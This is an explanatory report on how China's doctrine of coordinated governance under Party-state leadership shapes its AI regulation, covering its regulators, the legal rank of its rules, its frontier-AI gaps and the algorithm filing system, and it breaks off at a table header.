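# How China's state-centered governance doctrice shapes its approach to AI safety regulation

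## Who regulates AI in China, and with what kinds of rules

China regulates artificial intelligence through general statutes on data and networks, ministry rules for particular kinds of AI, technical standards and policy documents. As of 4 November 2026, it had no single national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report on official plans to speed up work on one. No agency deals only with AI. Authority rests with the Party-state, the single system formed by the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs. Its official doctrine of coordinated governance holds that companies, industry bodies, experts and the public take part in governing, each in a role that the Party-state assigns.

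The part of this system most visible to companies is the requirement to register chatbots and other public generative AI services before releasing them, as Chakraborty (2026) explains in *Apple Clears Regulatory Step for Intelligence Rollout in China*. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot have completed the procedure, and Apple Intelligence, the writing, translation and image tools built into Apple's devices, has now done so after a long wait. In March 2026 Apple switched a feature on in China by mistake and soon pulled it. The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* cited a Shanghai lawyer, You Yunting, who thought the mistake had exposed the company to administrative penalties. On 15 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content and public AI services, published a list of seven phone-based AI services that it had cleared.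 The list included services from Apple, Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026).

China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a second agency, the industry ministry, then published updated licence records for Apple's new folding phone in October, which now included a filing number for the AI model on the device. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reports that Apple scheduled the public release for December. That is more than two years after the features first launched elsewhere. Apple could not lawfully launch without the filing, but regulators may not account for all of the delay, since Apple also had to build in models from Chinese partners.

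The question is how much the doctrine of coordinated governance explains rules like these, and how much they reflect other aims, such as controlling information or building up an industry. Beyond phones, the answer affects what Chinese companies can credibly promise about the most dangerous AI systems and what other countries can expect from an agreement with China.

### The Party, the cabinet and the legislature

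The Party leadership sets the direction of AI regulation in China. In *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), a Legal Daily interview on AI legislation, the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng says China makes its AI rules under the centralized and unified leadership of the Party's Central Committee. This stock phrase indicates who holds final authority, but not how much of any given rule the leadership decides itself.

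The CAC is both a state regulator and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Its website carries both names, and the same staff serves under both. The CAC can issue rules and penalize companies because it is a state body. It also answers directly to the leadership as a Party office, which gives it more influence among ministries than its formal rank would suggest.

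The State Council, China's cabinet, issues its own regulations, sends policy opinions to ministries and local governments, and prepares many of the bills that the legislature considers. In August 2026, for example, the justice minister presented, on the State Council's behalf, a revised road traffic law with new provisions for self-driving cars (Zhang 2026, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告*).

Only China's national legislature, the National People's Congress, and its Standing Committee can pass laws. The full congress normally meets once a year, and the Standing Committee does most of the work between sessions. The committee's formal powers extend beyond lawmaking. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), in a session that closed on 6 November 2026 it adopted several laws, ratified the agreement establishing a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation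 Organization, and removed the minister of industry and information technology. So far, though, the legislature has left most of the detailed work on AI to regulators.

### The regulators

The CAC led the drafting of most AI-specific rules, and it runs the filing system and the security assessments, which are documented checks of a service's risks. By the end of March 2025, companies had filed 346 generative AI services, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services as of 31 October 2026, plus 955 applications registered locally because they run on a model that someone else had already filed.

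Other bodies keep the powers they held before generative AI arrived. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* sets out the division:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry, helps to write technical standards and shares responsibility for ethics review. It also licenses telecom equipment, hence its part in Apple's case.
- The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, pursues AI-enabled fraud, deepfake offences and cybercrime, often together with the CAC.
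- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research and innovation policy.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, supports AI infrastructure.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition and consumer protection, including algorithms that discriminate between customers.

Health and financial regulators cover AI in their own fields. The agencies often issue documents jointly. The CAC and four other agencies issued the 2026 measures on AI companions, and the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry released that year's policy on AI agents, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Some of these bodies exist to promote AI and others to police it, so a joint document has to satisfy both.

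TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards under the CAC's oversight, supplies the technical detail. It has no power to punish violations. The two bodies work together. In late 2025, for example, the CAC was preparing measures and TC260 was preparing practical guidelines across topics ranging from AI companions to AI chips, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*.

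### What each rank of rule can compel

How far a document binds a company depends on the document's legal rank as well as its wording. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating policy instruments as interchangeable, because a statute may create a duty but leave later rules to set out how it works, while voluntary guidance may describe a practice in detail but carry no penalty. China has examples of both. Its Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, specifies which kinds of document may create penalties.

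**Laws** come from the legislature and can create any kind of administrative penalty, including detention. The three that matter most for AI are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

**Administrative regulations** come from the State Council. They can create any administrative penalty except detention. They can also establish licences, such as the telecom equipment licence for Apple's phone.

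Ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue **departmental rules** by formal order. These rules bind companies, but their penalties must mostly come from a higher law. Where no higher law exists, the rules can create only warnings, public reprimands and fines up to a limit set by the State Council. The Administrative Licensing Law also bars them from creating new licences. The 2023 generative AI measures are departmental rules, and they require a filing (bei'an), in which the company submits information and receives a record number.

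**Normative documents** are notices, trial measures and policy opinions that do not take the form of a rule. They can spell out how officials will apply existing duties, but they cannot create penalties. The State Council uses policy opinions mainly to tell ministries and local governments what to promote.

**National standards** are either mandatory or recommended. Mandatory standards (GB) are legally binding. Recommended standards (GB/T) are officially voluntary, but regulators consult them when judging whether a company has complied with the law.

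**Non-binding frameworks and guides**, such as TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, list risks and suggest measures. Some of their content later appears in rules and standards.

Most Chinese AI regulation is in the middle of this hierarchy. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a law firm's survey of the field, describes it as a set of departmental rules and normative documents based on the three laws. Agencies can regulate a new product quickly, without waiting for the legislature, but the rules they issue have limited legal force.

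A rule's legal rank is also a poor guide to its practical weight. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature added in 2025, ranks at the top and deals expressly with AI. It directs the state to support innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and security supervision, but it gives companies no detailed duties. TC260's basic security requirements of February 2024 ranked near the bottom, but they were far more useful to a company preparing a filing because they set out what to examine in its training data and model and how to conduct the security assessment.

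The main instruments appear below, with dates chiefly from Legal 500, Morrison Foerster and zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index of official documents.

| Date | Instrument | Issuer | Legal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued Dec 2021, in force Mar 2022 | Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions | CAC and others | Departmental rule |
| In force Jan 2023 | Deep Synthesis Provisions | CAC and others | Departmental rule |
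| Issued Jul 2023, in force Aug 2023 | Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | CAC and others | Departmental rule |
| Feb 2024 | Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services | TC260 | Non-binding technical document |
| Sep 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Non-binding framework |
| Sep 2024 | Network Data Security Management Regulations | State Council | Administrative regulation |
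| Mar 2025 | Facial Recognition Security Measures | CAC and police ministry | Departmental rule |
| Issued Mar 2025, in force Sep 2025 | Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Content | CAC and others | Normative document |
| 2025 | GB 45438-2025, on labelling methods | Standardization Administration | Mandatory national standard |
| Jul 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Chinese government | Non-binding policy document |
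| Aug 2025 | "AI Plus" Opinions | State Council | Policy opinion |
| Sep 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 | Non-binding framework |
| 2025 | Cybersecurity Law amendment, Article 20 | NPC Standing Committee | Law |
| In force Mar 2026 | AI Ethics Review Measures (Trial) | Industry ministry and others | Normative document |
| Issued Apr 2026, in force Jul 2026 | Interim Measures for Anthropomorphic AI Services | CAC and others | Departmental rule |
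| May 2026 | Implementation Opinions on AI Agents | CAC, planning commission, industry ministry | Policy opinion |
| Sep 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Non-binding framework |

### One word for safety and security

Several of these titles contain the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English speakers working on AI tend to distinguish the two, usually using "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour and "security" for protection against attackers. Translators of *anquan* have to pick one, and they do so inconsistently. Morrison Foerster lists TC260's September 2026 document under the heading "Security Governance" but calls it a "Safety Governance Framework" in the entry beneath. The zh-ai-community index uses "safety" for that document and "security" for the facial recognition measures, although the Chinese word is the same in both.

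Chinese agencies' mandates are defined in terms of *anquan*, a broad word that covers both safety and security. *Wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity. *Guojia anquan* is national security, which under Xi includes the political security of the Party's rule alongside military, economic and technological matters. *Anquan* problems therefore include stolen databases, online content that officials think could stir up unrest, and AI systems that help someone make a weapon or that their operators can no longer stop. A regulator that already has an *anquan* mandate can take on these AI hazards without asking for a new law or a new agency.

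The broad Chinese word translated as "safety" makes it easy to group hazards such as prohibited content and catastrophic accidents together, but it does not determine how much attention each one gets. Chinese also has narrower terms, such as *shikong* (loss of control), which means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. A Chinese document with "AI safety" in its English title may deal mostly with prohibited content or with catastrophic accidents, and readers can tell which only from the risks it lists.

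### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of tasks, from writing code to answering questions about chemistry. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take several steps and change something in the outside world before a person reviews the result.

By mid-2026, the Chinese field had widened from DeepSeek to include Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. Prabhakar and colleagues report that independent assessments at that time placed the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. With a lag that short, a dangerous capability that appears in an American model could plausibly reach a Chinese one within a year.

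China's main generative AI rules, the 2023 measures, apply to services that companies offer to the public and leave out research and development that the public cannot use. Apple's writing tools and DeepSeek's chatbot therefore fall under the same filing requirement, while a far more capable model that a laboratory keeps for its own researchers is exempt.

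## Coordinated governance under Party and state leadership

Chinese officials apply the doctrine of coordinated governance to neighbourhood disputes as well as AI, and they settled most of its wording long before they had to regulate chatbots. The English term covers two phrases they use: *duoyuan gongzhi* (多元共治), "many parties governing together", and *xietong zhili* (协同治理), "governing in coordination".

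No single text founded the doctrine. It takes the form of a formula that the leadership reissues every few years with small changes and that ministries then adapt to their own fields. These are the main versions:

| Date | Occasion | Chinese wording | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2004 | Central Committee decision | 党委领导、政府负责、社会协同、公众参与 | Party committees lead, government takes responsibility, society coordinates, the public participates |
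| Oct 2017 | Report to the 19th Party Congress | The 2004 wording plus 法治保障, and 共建共治共享 | Adds "the rule of law safeguards", and "build together, govern together, share together" |
| Apr 2018 | Xi Jinping's speech on internet policy | 党委领导、政府管理、企业履责、社会监督、网民自律 | Party committees lead, government manages, companies fulfil duties, society supervises, internet users discipline themselves |
| Oct 2019 | Central Committee plenum | The 2017 wording plus 民主协商 and 科技支撑 | Adds "democratic consultation" and "technology supports" |
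| Sep 2021 | Opinions on algorithms from nine agencies | 政府监管、企业履责、行业自律、社会监督 | Government supervises, companies fulfil duties, industry disciplines itself, society supervises |

### From managing society to governing it

The CCP Central Committee, a body of several hundred senior officials that adopts the Party's major decisions, set out the four-part formula in its *Decision on Strengthening the Party's Ability To Govern* (2004). The decision presents the formula as a pattern of "social management", in a chapter that also covers welfare, petitions and public order. A few lines later, it repeats the old maxim that stability overrides everything else.

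The Committee gave the other parties fairly specific roles. It wanted associations and industry bodies to provide services, pass on demands and regulate conduct. Experts would review technical decisions, and officials would hold hearings or give public notice on matters that closely affect people's interests. It also wanted closer supervision of social organizations and more Party branches inside them and inside private companies. Under this formula, the Party therefore leads the participants from within as well as from above.

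In the same decision's chapter on ideology and public opinion, the Committee called for an internet governance system that combined legal rules, administrative supervision, industry self-discipline and technical safeguards. Chinese internet policy thus gave industry a part in the effort to steer what people read, years before algorithms became a separate concern.

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, added the rule of law to the formula in 2012. The Party's 2013 reform decision, as published by Xinhua, replaced the 2004 decision's term "social management" (*shehui guanli*) with "social governance" (*shehui zhili*) and set the goal of a society both full of vitality and orderly. *Guanli* suggests officials acting on the public, while *zhili* leaves room for other people to do some of the work. According to Sichuan University's 2019 collection of Xi's remarks on internet policy, he told the Politburo,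 the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, in October 2016 that governance was moving from one-way management to two-way interaction, and from government supervision alone towards more coordination with society.

The 2017 congress report added the slogan about building, governing and sharing together. In 2019 the Central Committee raised it from a "pattern" to a "system", and the communiqué printed in 中国文化报 (2019) ties that system directly to social stability and national security. Xinhua's *China to uphold, improve social governance system* (2019) gives English readers a softer translation of the slogan, "collaboration, participation and common interests", which sounds closer to Western theories of shared decision-making than the Chinese does.

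Over fifteen years the formula grew from four parts to seven, adding consultation, law and technology, but the Party and the government kept the first two places. Consultation gives people outside the state more chances to be heard, but none of the three additions gives them the power to make decisions.

### The versions for the internet and for algorithms

Xi gave the internet version of the formula at a national conference on cybersecurity and digital policy in April 2018. The main public record at the time was a news agency summary by Zhang and Zhu (2018), which DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, published in English as *Translation: Xi Jinping's April 20 Speech*. Xi named companies, society and internet users where the general formula has "society" and "the public". He gave each actor a separate verb, and the government's was "manage",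 which the Party had dropped from its general formula five years earlier.

Xi also demanded that officials hold internet companies to their primary responsibility, the duty to prevent and answer for harms on their own services, so that the internet would never become a platform for harmful information and rumour. In another part of the speech, published in English much later as *Redouble Our Efforts to Strengthen Cyber Capabilities* (Xi, 2025), he warned that the Party would not hold power for long if it failed to adapt to the internet. Keeping the Party in power is therefore an explicit aim of the doctrine as applied to the internet.

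DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* describes "comprehensive network governance capabilities", Xi's heading for the five roles, as a new catch-all phrase. The phrase was only partly new, because Xi had called for a "comprehensive network governance system" at a Politburo session in December 2017, according to the Sichuan University collection.

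In September 2021 the CAC and eight other bodies, including the Party's Central Propaganda Department, adapted the formula to algorithms. Their guiding opinions, which DigiChina's *Translation: Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) gives in both languages, set a goal of about three years for building a full system of algorithm governance. The four roles come with instructions:

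- Government departments monitor algorithms, assess their risks, run a filing system and punish violations.
- Companies set up internal systems of responsibility for algorithm *anquan* and answer for the results of the algorithms they use. The Chinese text also requires an ethics review system, which the English translation leaves out.
- Industry bodies spread technical knowledge, recruit experts and build up their own capacity to help.
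- Internet users report problems. The government takes up their complaints, and companies tell them the outcome.

In 2018, users were expected to discipline themselves. The opinions instead give users the role of supervising companies and make self-discipline the role of industry. Party committees are missing from the list of roles, but the opinions still affirm the Party's authority. They open with Xi's thought as their guiding ideology, tell companies to uphold the correct political direction, and carry the Propaganda Department's name.

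In this document, the agencies also gave the doctrine's two Chinese terms different meanings, using *duoyuan gongzhi* for the four roles and *xietong zhili* for cooperation among government departments. A Chinese text that praises "coordinated governance" may therefore refer only to ministries working together, and not to the involvement of companies or the public.

### What the doctrine claims

Taken together, these texts make a claim about participation, a claim about authority and a claim about priorities.

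The doctrine holds that the state cannot govern well alone. In an April 2016 speech, reprinted in the Sichuan University collection, Xi called network security a shared responsibility of the government, companies, social organizations and internet users. That November, the legislature put similar language into Article 6 of the original Cybersecurity Law, which refers to the whole of society taking part. The state has a practical reason to involve others, because companies can see how their systems behave before any inspector can, and users come across failures that neither companies nor inspectors have looked for. Most of the participation that the texts describe is work such as checking, reporting, advising and training, and very little of it is voting or bargaining.

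The doctrine holds that the Party-state assigns the roles in governance. The 2021 opinions call for a rational overall layout and clearer "rights, obligations and responsibilities" for government itself as well as for companies, industry bodies and users. In his 2016 speech, Xi used the image of concentric circles to describe mobilizing people of every group under the Party's leadership towards national rejuvenation. In *Build a Better Cyberspace*, a message from November 2021, Xi (2023) likewise puts the responsibilities of Party committees and governments ahead of what platforms, social organizations and users should do.

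The most recent major restatement is blunter. At a Politburo session in November 2025, Xi called for the central leadership to head a joint effort to govern the internet, according to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He wanted officials to use policy guidance and administrative permits to connect government supervision with industry self-discipline. The Chinese report in People's Daily (2025) uses the verb *xianjie* (衔接), which means to join two things end to end, so self-discipline in this sense starts where supervision stops.

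Under this doctrine, development and *anquan* must advance together. Xi said in 2016 that *anquan* is the precondition of development and development the guarantee of *anquan*. He also warned against seeking absolute security at any cost, because the burden would be heavy and other things would suffer. Article 3 of the 2016 Cybersecurity Law gave equal weight to network security and digital development. In *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translated by Cowhig (2026), the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng argues that the law's new AI provision now confirms the same balance in statute, after several departmental rules had already adopted it.

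Equal weight is hard to apply when the two goals conflict. If a longer testing period would catch more dangerous failures but delay a Chinese model by six months, the doctrine has no rule for choosing. The standards committee TC260 did not settle the matter in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which in a single sentence calls innovation the "first priority" and risk prevention the starting point and end point of the work. Someone with authority therefore has to decide, and the doctrine's claim about authority makes clear who that is. This makes the doctrine a better guide to the shape of Chinese rules than to their strictness, because it is consistent with lenient supervision one year and crackdowns the next.

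### "Inclusive and prudent", "categorized and graded"

Two stock phrases describe how supervisors should strike this balance from case to case. Both appear in the 2023 generative AI measures.

"Inclusive and prudent" (*baorong shenshen*, 包容审慎) began as economic policy. Premier Li Keqiang used the phrase in his 2017 work report to describe how new industries should be regulated, when ride-hailing and bicycle-sharing companies were growing faster than the rules for them. The State Council made it a legal duty in its 2019 regulation on the business environment. Agencies must leave new technologies room to develop while ensuring quality and safety, and they may not simply ban a new technology or leave it unsupervised.

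For AI, TC260's framework explains "inclusive" as room to make and correct mistakes, for example in a regulatory sandbox, where a company tests a product under controlled conditions. "Prudent" means keeping to a bottom line, under which authorities should act promptly on risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security or human survival. Officials still have to judge how much harm to tolerate before acting.

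Under "categorized and graded" supervision (*fenlei fenji*, 分类分级), regulators categorize systems by kind, such as medical tools, news feeds and companion chatbots, so that each gets suitable rules. They also grade systems by how much harm they could do, so that the riskiest get the closest attention. In the 2021 opinions, the purpose was to identify high-risk algorithms and govern them precisely. TC260's framework grades AI risks by the setting in which a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The same medical model could therefore get a different grade in one clinic than in a thousand hospitals.

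Regulators in many countries use risk categories and sandboxes. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk, and British financial regulators were running sandboxes before Chinese AI regulators adopted the term. China's doctrine differs in that the Party-state keeps control of the categories and can move a system from one to another as its concerns change.

### How the doctrine differs from other models

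"Coordinated governance" sounds like "collaborative governance", a well-known idea in Western public administration. *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008), a review of 137 cases by the political scientists Chris Ansell and Alison Gash, gave that idea its standard definition. Under this definition, a public agency sets up a formal forum that includes participants from outside the state. The participants must meet as a group, aim for consensus, and take part directly in the decision rather than only give advice. A fishing quota that officials, fishers and conservation groups negotiate together in such a forum would qualify.

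The Chinese doctrine involves a public agency and outside participants, but it does not require consensus or a shared decision. A ministry that consults fifteen companies and then writes the rule it prefers has followed the doctrine. By Ansell and Gash's standard for collaboration, it has only consulted. The doctrine does permit real collaboration, and some drafting groups may well work by consensus.

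Multi-stakeholder internet governance gives the state a smaller role. Its best-known institution is ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Companies, engineers, user groups and governments all take part, but governments act mostly through an advisory committee. The usual definition of internet governance, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in Tunis in 2005, refers to governments, business and civil society acting "in their respective roles". That phrase could almost come from a Chinese document, and it leaves open who assigns the roles.

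In his 2018 speech, Xi put Party committees in charge of internet governance at home, but internationally, according to Zhang and Zhu's summary, he wanted governments, international organizations, companies, technical communities, civil groups and individuals to take part, and named no leader. The difference makes sense, since no Party committee could lead the whole world's internet and China would hardly accept another government in that position. It also lets Chinese diplomats endorse broad participation abroad without accepting similar participation as a limit on the state at home.

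Under industry self-regulation, private bodies make the rules. American video game companies, for instance, set up an age-rating board in 1994, when Congress was threatening to legislate. The board writes the rating criteria and penalizes publishers who break its rules. The Chinese phrase *hangye zilü* (行业自律) is often translated as "self-regulation", but "self-discipline" is closer. The industry disciplines itself to meet aims the state has chosen, and the state keeps its power to punish.

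Under coordinated governance, officials may name only the result they want and leave the company to work out the method, find its own failures and report them. Outsiders most often confuse this doctrine with plain command, in which an official tells a company what to do and checks whether it has obeyed. Coordinated governance can be more flexible than command, but it can also be harsher, because a company that has followed every written instruction may still have failed in its duty if harm occurs.

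In practice, these differences lie in who can convene the participants, block a decision, and change the participants' roles. Under the Chinese doctrine, the Party-state can do all three. Companies may have great influence over its decisions, but they have no formal veto.

### Two hard cases

The Internet Society of China, founded in 2001, developed under the industry ministry's supervision, and its members include carriers, platforms and research institutes. In 2002 it drew up a public pledge of self-discipline in which companies, including Yahoo, promised to keep information that could threaten state security or social stability off their services. In November 2025 it issued *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), a "group standard" on how platforms should manage their recommendation algorithms. Associations may issue group standards, and companies may choose whether to adopt them.

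Supervision alone does not show whether an association like this takes part in governing or is simply an arm of the state, because the doctrine expects supervision. Chinese law traditionally places an association under both the civil affairs authorities, which register it, and a supervising agency in its own field. The 2013 reform decision ordered industry associations to separate from government agencies. A 2015 plan then separated their staff, finances and functions from those of the ministries, but the Party continued to lead the associations through other channels.

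The 2004 decision offers a better test because it gives associations the job of passing on demands as well as regulating conduct. An association fits the doctrine if it carries its members' objections to the ministry and sometimes gets a rule changed. If the ministry chooses the association's leaders and drafts its standards, and no demands or objections ever reach the ministry through it, then the association only carries out the ministry's commands and should not be listed as a separate participant.

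The other hard case is a standard drafted by the companies it will bind. TC260 prepared its 2026 framework with specialist bodies, research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance, but that framework is not binding. The problem is harder with a mandatory national standard, such as the one on labelling AI-generated content. By law, a government department proposes a mandatory standard and organizes the drafting, and the State Council or a body it authorizes approves the result. A company that lends engineers to the drafting group can still shape the test methods, which affect its own costs and those of its smaller rivals.

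The doctrine allows companies this kind of influence as long as officials decide whether to issue the standard. The arrangement would be self-regulation if companies could publish a binding standard over the regulator's objection, and closer to the collaborative governance Ansell and Gash describe if issuing a standard required the companies' consent.

Formal state approval may conceal a transfer of real power to companies. Officials who do not understand a proposed test cannot easily reject it, so the companies may in effect decide while the paperwork shows the state in charge. The final text and the list of drafters would look the same whether officials or companies made the decisions, so a researcher would need the successive drafts and an account of who asked for which change to tell the difference.

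### Is the formula only rhetoric?

A sceptic can point out that the formula appears in documents on subjects as varied as village disputes, online rumours and algorithms, and in TC260's 2026 framework. Officials have good reason to repeat the leadership's language whether or not it affects what they do. On this view, the real policy is control, and talk of many parties governing together makes it sound agreeable. *Translation: China's New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* presents an essay by Zhuang (2018), then the new head of the CAC. DigiChina's introduction describes a programme for the Party to extend its control over social media and the flow of information. Zhuang published the essay only five months after Xi had set out the five roles.

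Some Chinese scholars also find that practice falls short of the doctrine. Gu and Guo (2025), in *算法偏误的公共治理*, a study of how China deals with biased algorithms, conclude that government, business and social groups have all made efforts, but that these remain limited in breadth, depth and durability. They want the government to stop relying only on administrative measures and move towards "metagovernance", which means organizing the conditions under which others can govern. Since they recommend this as a change, they evidently do not think the doctrine describes current practice. Their subject is bias, however, and the pattern may differ where the state cares more about the outcome.

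By contrast, *State, Society, and Market*, an academic article on Chinese AI governance, argues that social attitudes and commercial interests, as well as the state, have shaped child protection and content regulation. China's controls on gaming addiction, for example, date from 2005, and regulators later extended them to video apps and generative AI. The article attributes this expansion mainly to social concern for children. Such controls are a favourable case for the argument, because parents, companies and officials can agree on much about children's screen time. The article leaves politically sensitive fields for separate study. It also describes Chinese AI governance as a network with several centres, which may be true in practice but is not how the Party describes it.

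A more modest defence of the formula is that it works as an instruction to officials. The 2021 opinions asked for an algorithm filing system, and by the end of that year the CAC and other agencies had issued a binding rule that created one. But the CAC had already published a draft of the rule in August, three weeks before the opinions, which weakens the evidence that the opinions prompted it. The doctrine may have guided the people who wrote both documents, or they may equally have wanted a filing system for other reasons and found suitable language for it afterwards.

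Better evidence would be behaviour that the formula predicts but a simple wish for control does not. Examples would be drafts that changed after companies or experts objected, especially if officials gave their reasons, and user complaints that led to penalties in cases the regulator had not already chosen to pursue. If agencies in countries with no such formula divided the work between state and companies in much the same way, that would count against the doctrine as an explanation, because the technology or the cost of inspection could explain the division instead.

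The most informative cases are those in which an assigned role conflicts with what officials want. An expert panel may advise against a rule that an agency has already announced, or an association may ask for a delay that embarrasses the ministry above it. If officials give way in such cases, even though nobody could force them to, the roles constrain them to some extent. If they consult only when they expect agreement, the sceptic is largely right.

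## The algorithm filing system

The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions took effect on 1 March 2022, and the CAC opened a website for algorithm filings the same day. Companies use the site to submit a filing and follow its progress, and anyone can look up the published results, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

The rules cover five types of algorithm: those that generate content, personalize recommendations, rank items, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. Any company that uses one to provide an online information service in mainland China has duties, but only some of these companies have to file. The duties that apply to all of them include letting users switch off personalized recommendations and not designing algorithms that lead users into addiction.

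### The duty to file

Article 24 applies to services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", in DigiChina's translation. Providers must file within ten working days of starting the service, update the filing within ten working days of any change to the filed information, and cancel it within twenty working days of closing the service.

Companies must update a filing when the filed information changes, but an algorithm may change while that information stays the same. Many recommendation systems keep learning from what users watch, so a feed could behave quite differently after six months even though its filing was still accurate. However, if the company began to use facial data that it had not declared, it would have to update the filing.

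Regulators soon extended the system to "deep synthesis", their term for technology that generates or edits text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Deepfakes are the best-known example. The earlier 2022 rules covered algorithms that generate content, but the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), issued with the industry and police ministries, also covered suppliers. Xie, Ren and Zhou explain that both the company that offers a face-swapping app and the "technical supporter" that provides the underlying technology must file.

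A company that buys in the technology must file even if its supplier already has, according to Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a law firm's guide to the procedure. A company in both roles files twice. Baidu filed Ernie once for its consumer app and website and again for its business products, as Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reports. (Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.)

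The deep synthesis rules also require prominent labels on synthetic media that could confuse the public, such as imitated voices, according to the English text from CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights laws. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, products that generate nothing need only the algorithm filing, but public generative AI services now need a separate one as well.

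### What the trigger catches and misses

The 2022 rules do not define opinion or mobilization services. Companies have to borrow a definition from the CAC's 2018 rules on security assessments, as the legal researcher Liu Tianlong (2025) points out in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a study of the filing duty. The 2018 definition covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and similar services, and any service with such a function attached. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could mobilize people to take a particular action.

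Officials interpret these words broadly. In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a guide for companies, the lawyers Wang and Yang warn that almost any service offering information to the public may qualify.

The provider of a short-video feed clearly has to file. The 2018 definition includes short video, and personalized recommendation is one of the five types of algorithm. The feed can also spread a rumour or a call to protest to millions of people within hours, which seems to be the kind of event the trigger was designed for.

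A delivery-dispatch algorithm is a harder case. It decides which rider collects which order and how long the trip should take. The 2022 rules clearly cover it, since dispatching is one of the five types they regulate and Article 20 requires platforms to protect workers' pay and rest. But assigning orders to riders doesn't give anyone a way to express opinions, so on a narrow reading of the filing requirement, the algorithm would not need to be filed.

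In practice, some delivery platforms do file. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) mentions filings that deal with harm to migrants working in food delivery. One possible legal basis is that the filing trigger applies to the whole service, and a delivery app with customer reviews or a sharing function has a feature from the 2018 list. A firm that sold only dispatch software to restaurants would have a stronger argument for not filing.

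The CAC also uses a "negative list" to deal with these platforms, covering the algorithms of food delivery and similar services. It reported the first results in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative list of algorithms*.

Companies do not have to register internal research models, which are also exempt from the 2023 generative AI measures. The filing rules apply to companies that use algorithms to provide information services to users, and Liu stresses that they regulate the service rather than the technology. The deep synthesis rules are slightly broader because they treat a laboratory that supplies its model to other companies' services as a technical supporter.

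Article 23 requires regulators to grade services by their influence on public opinion, their number of users, the importance of their data and how much they interfere in what users do. A large dispatch system would rank high on several of these measures, but the filing duty uses only the first. This suggests that the main concern behind the duty was the influence of algorithms on public opinion and collective action.

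### A video app's filing, step by step

The Guangzhou city government's guide to algorithm filing lists four main documents: a signed commitment, a statement on primary responsibility, a self-assessment report and a draft of the public entry. The guide would apply, for example, to a local company launching a short-video app whose algorithm picks each viewer's next clip.

The company first files information about itself. In its statement on primary responsibility, it names the department in charge of algorithm *anquan* and describes its internal policies for monitoring, emergencies, staff violations and ethics review. Officials must approve this record before the company can enter anything about the algorithm.

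The company next writes a self-assessment report. According to Zhong Lun, the report must describe the algorithm's workflow, data and model, and the "intervention strategies" the company uses to adjust its results. The company then sets out the risks and its controls, and judges for itself whether the algorithm is secure. The report for this app might discuss a false rumour that spreads before moderators see it, or a teenager who gets one extreme dieting clip after another. The controls might include a limit on how widely an unreviewed clip can spread, and a mode for minors.

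The online form requires more detail. Companies have to name each open-source or self-built dataset they used in training, give its source, and declare whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Sheehan and Du worked out much of the form's contents from screenshots in the registry's user manual.

Finally, the company links the algorithm to its app and drafts the text that the public will see. It must submit the filing within ten working days of launch. If the papers are complete, officials have thirty working days to accept it, issue a number and publish the entry. The company must then display the number prominently in the app, with a link to the entry.

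| Information | Regulator receives it | Public sees it |
|---|---|---|
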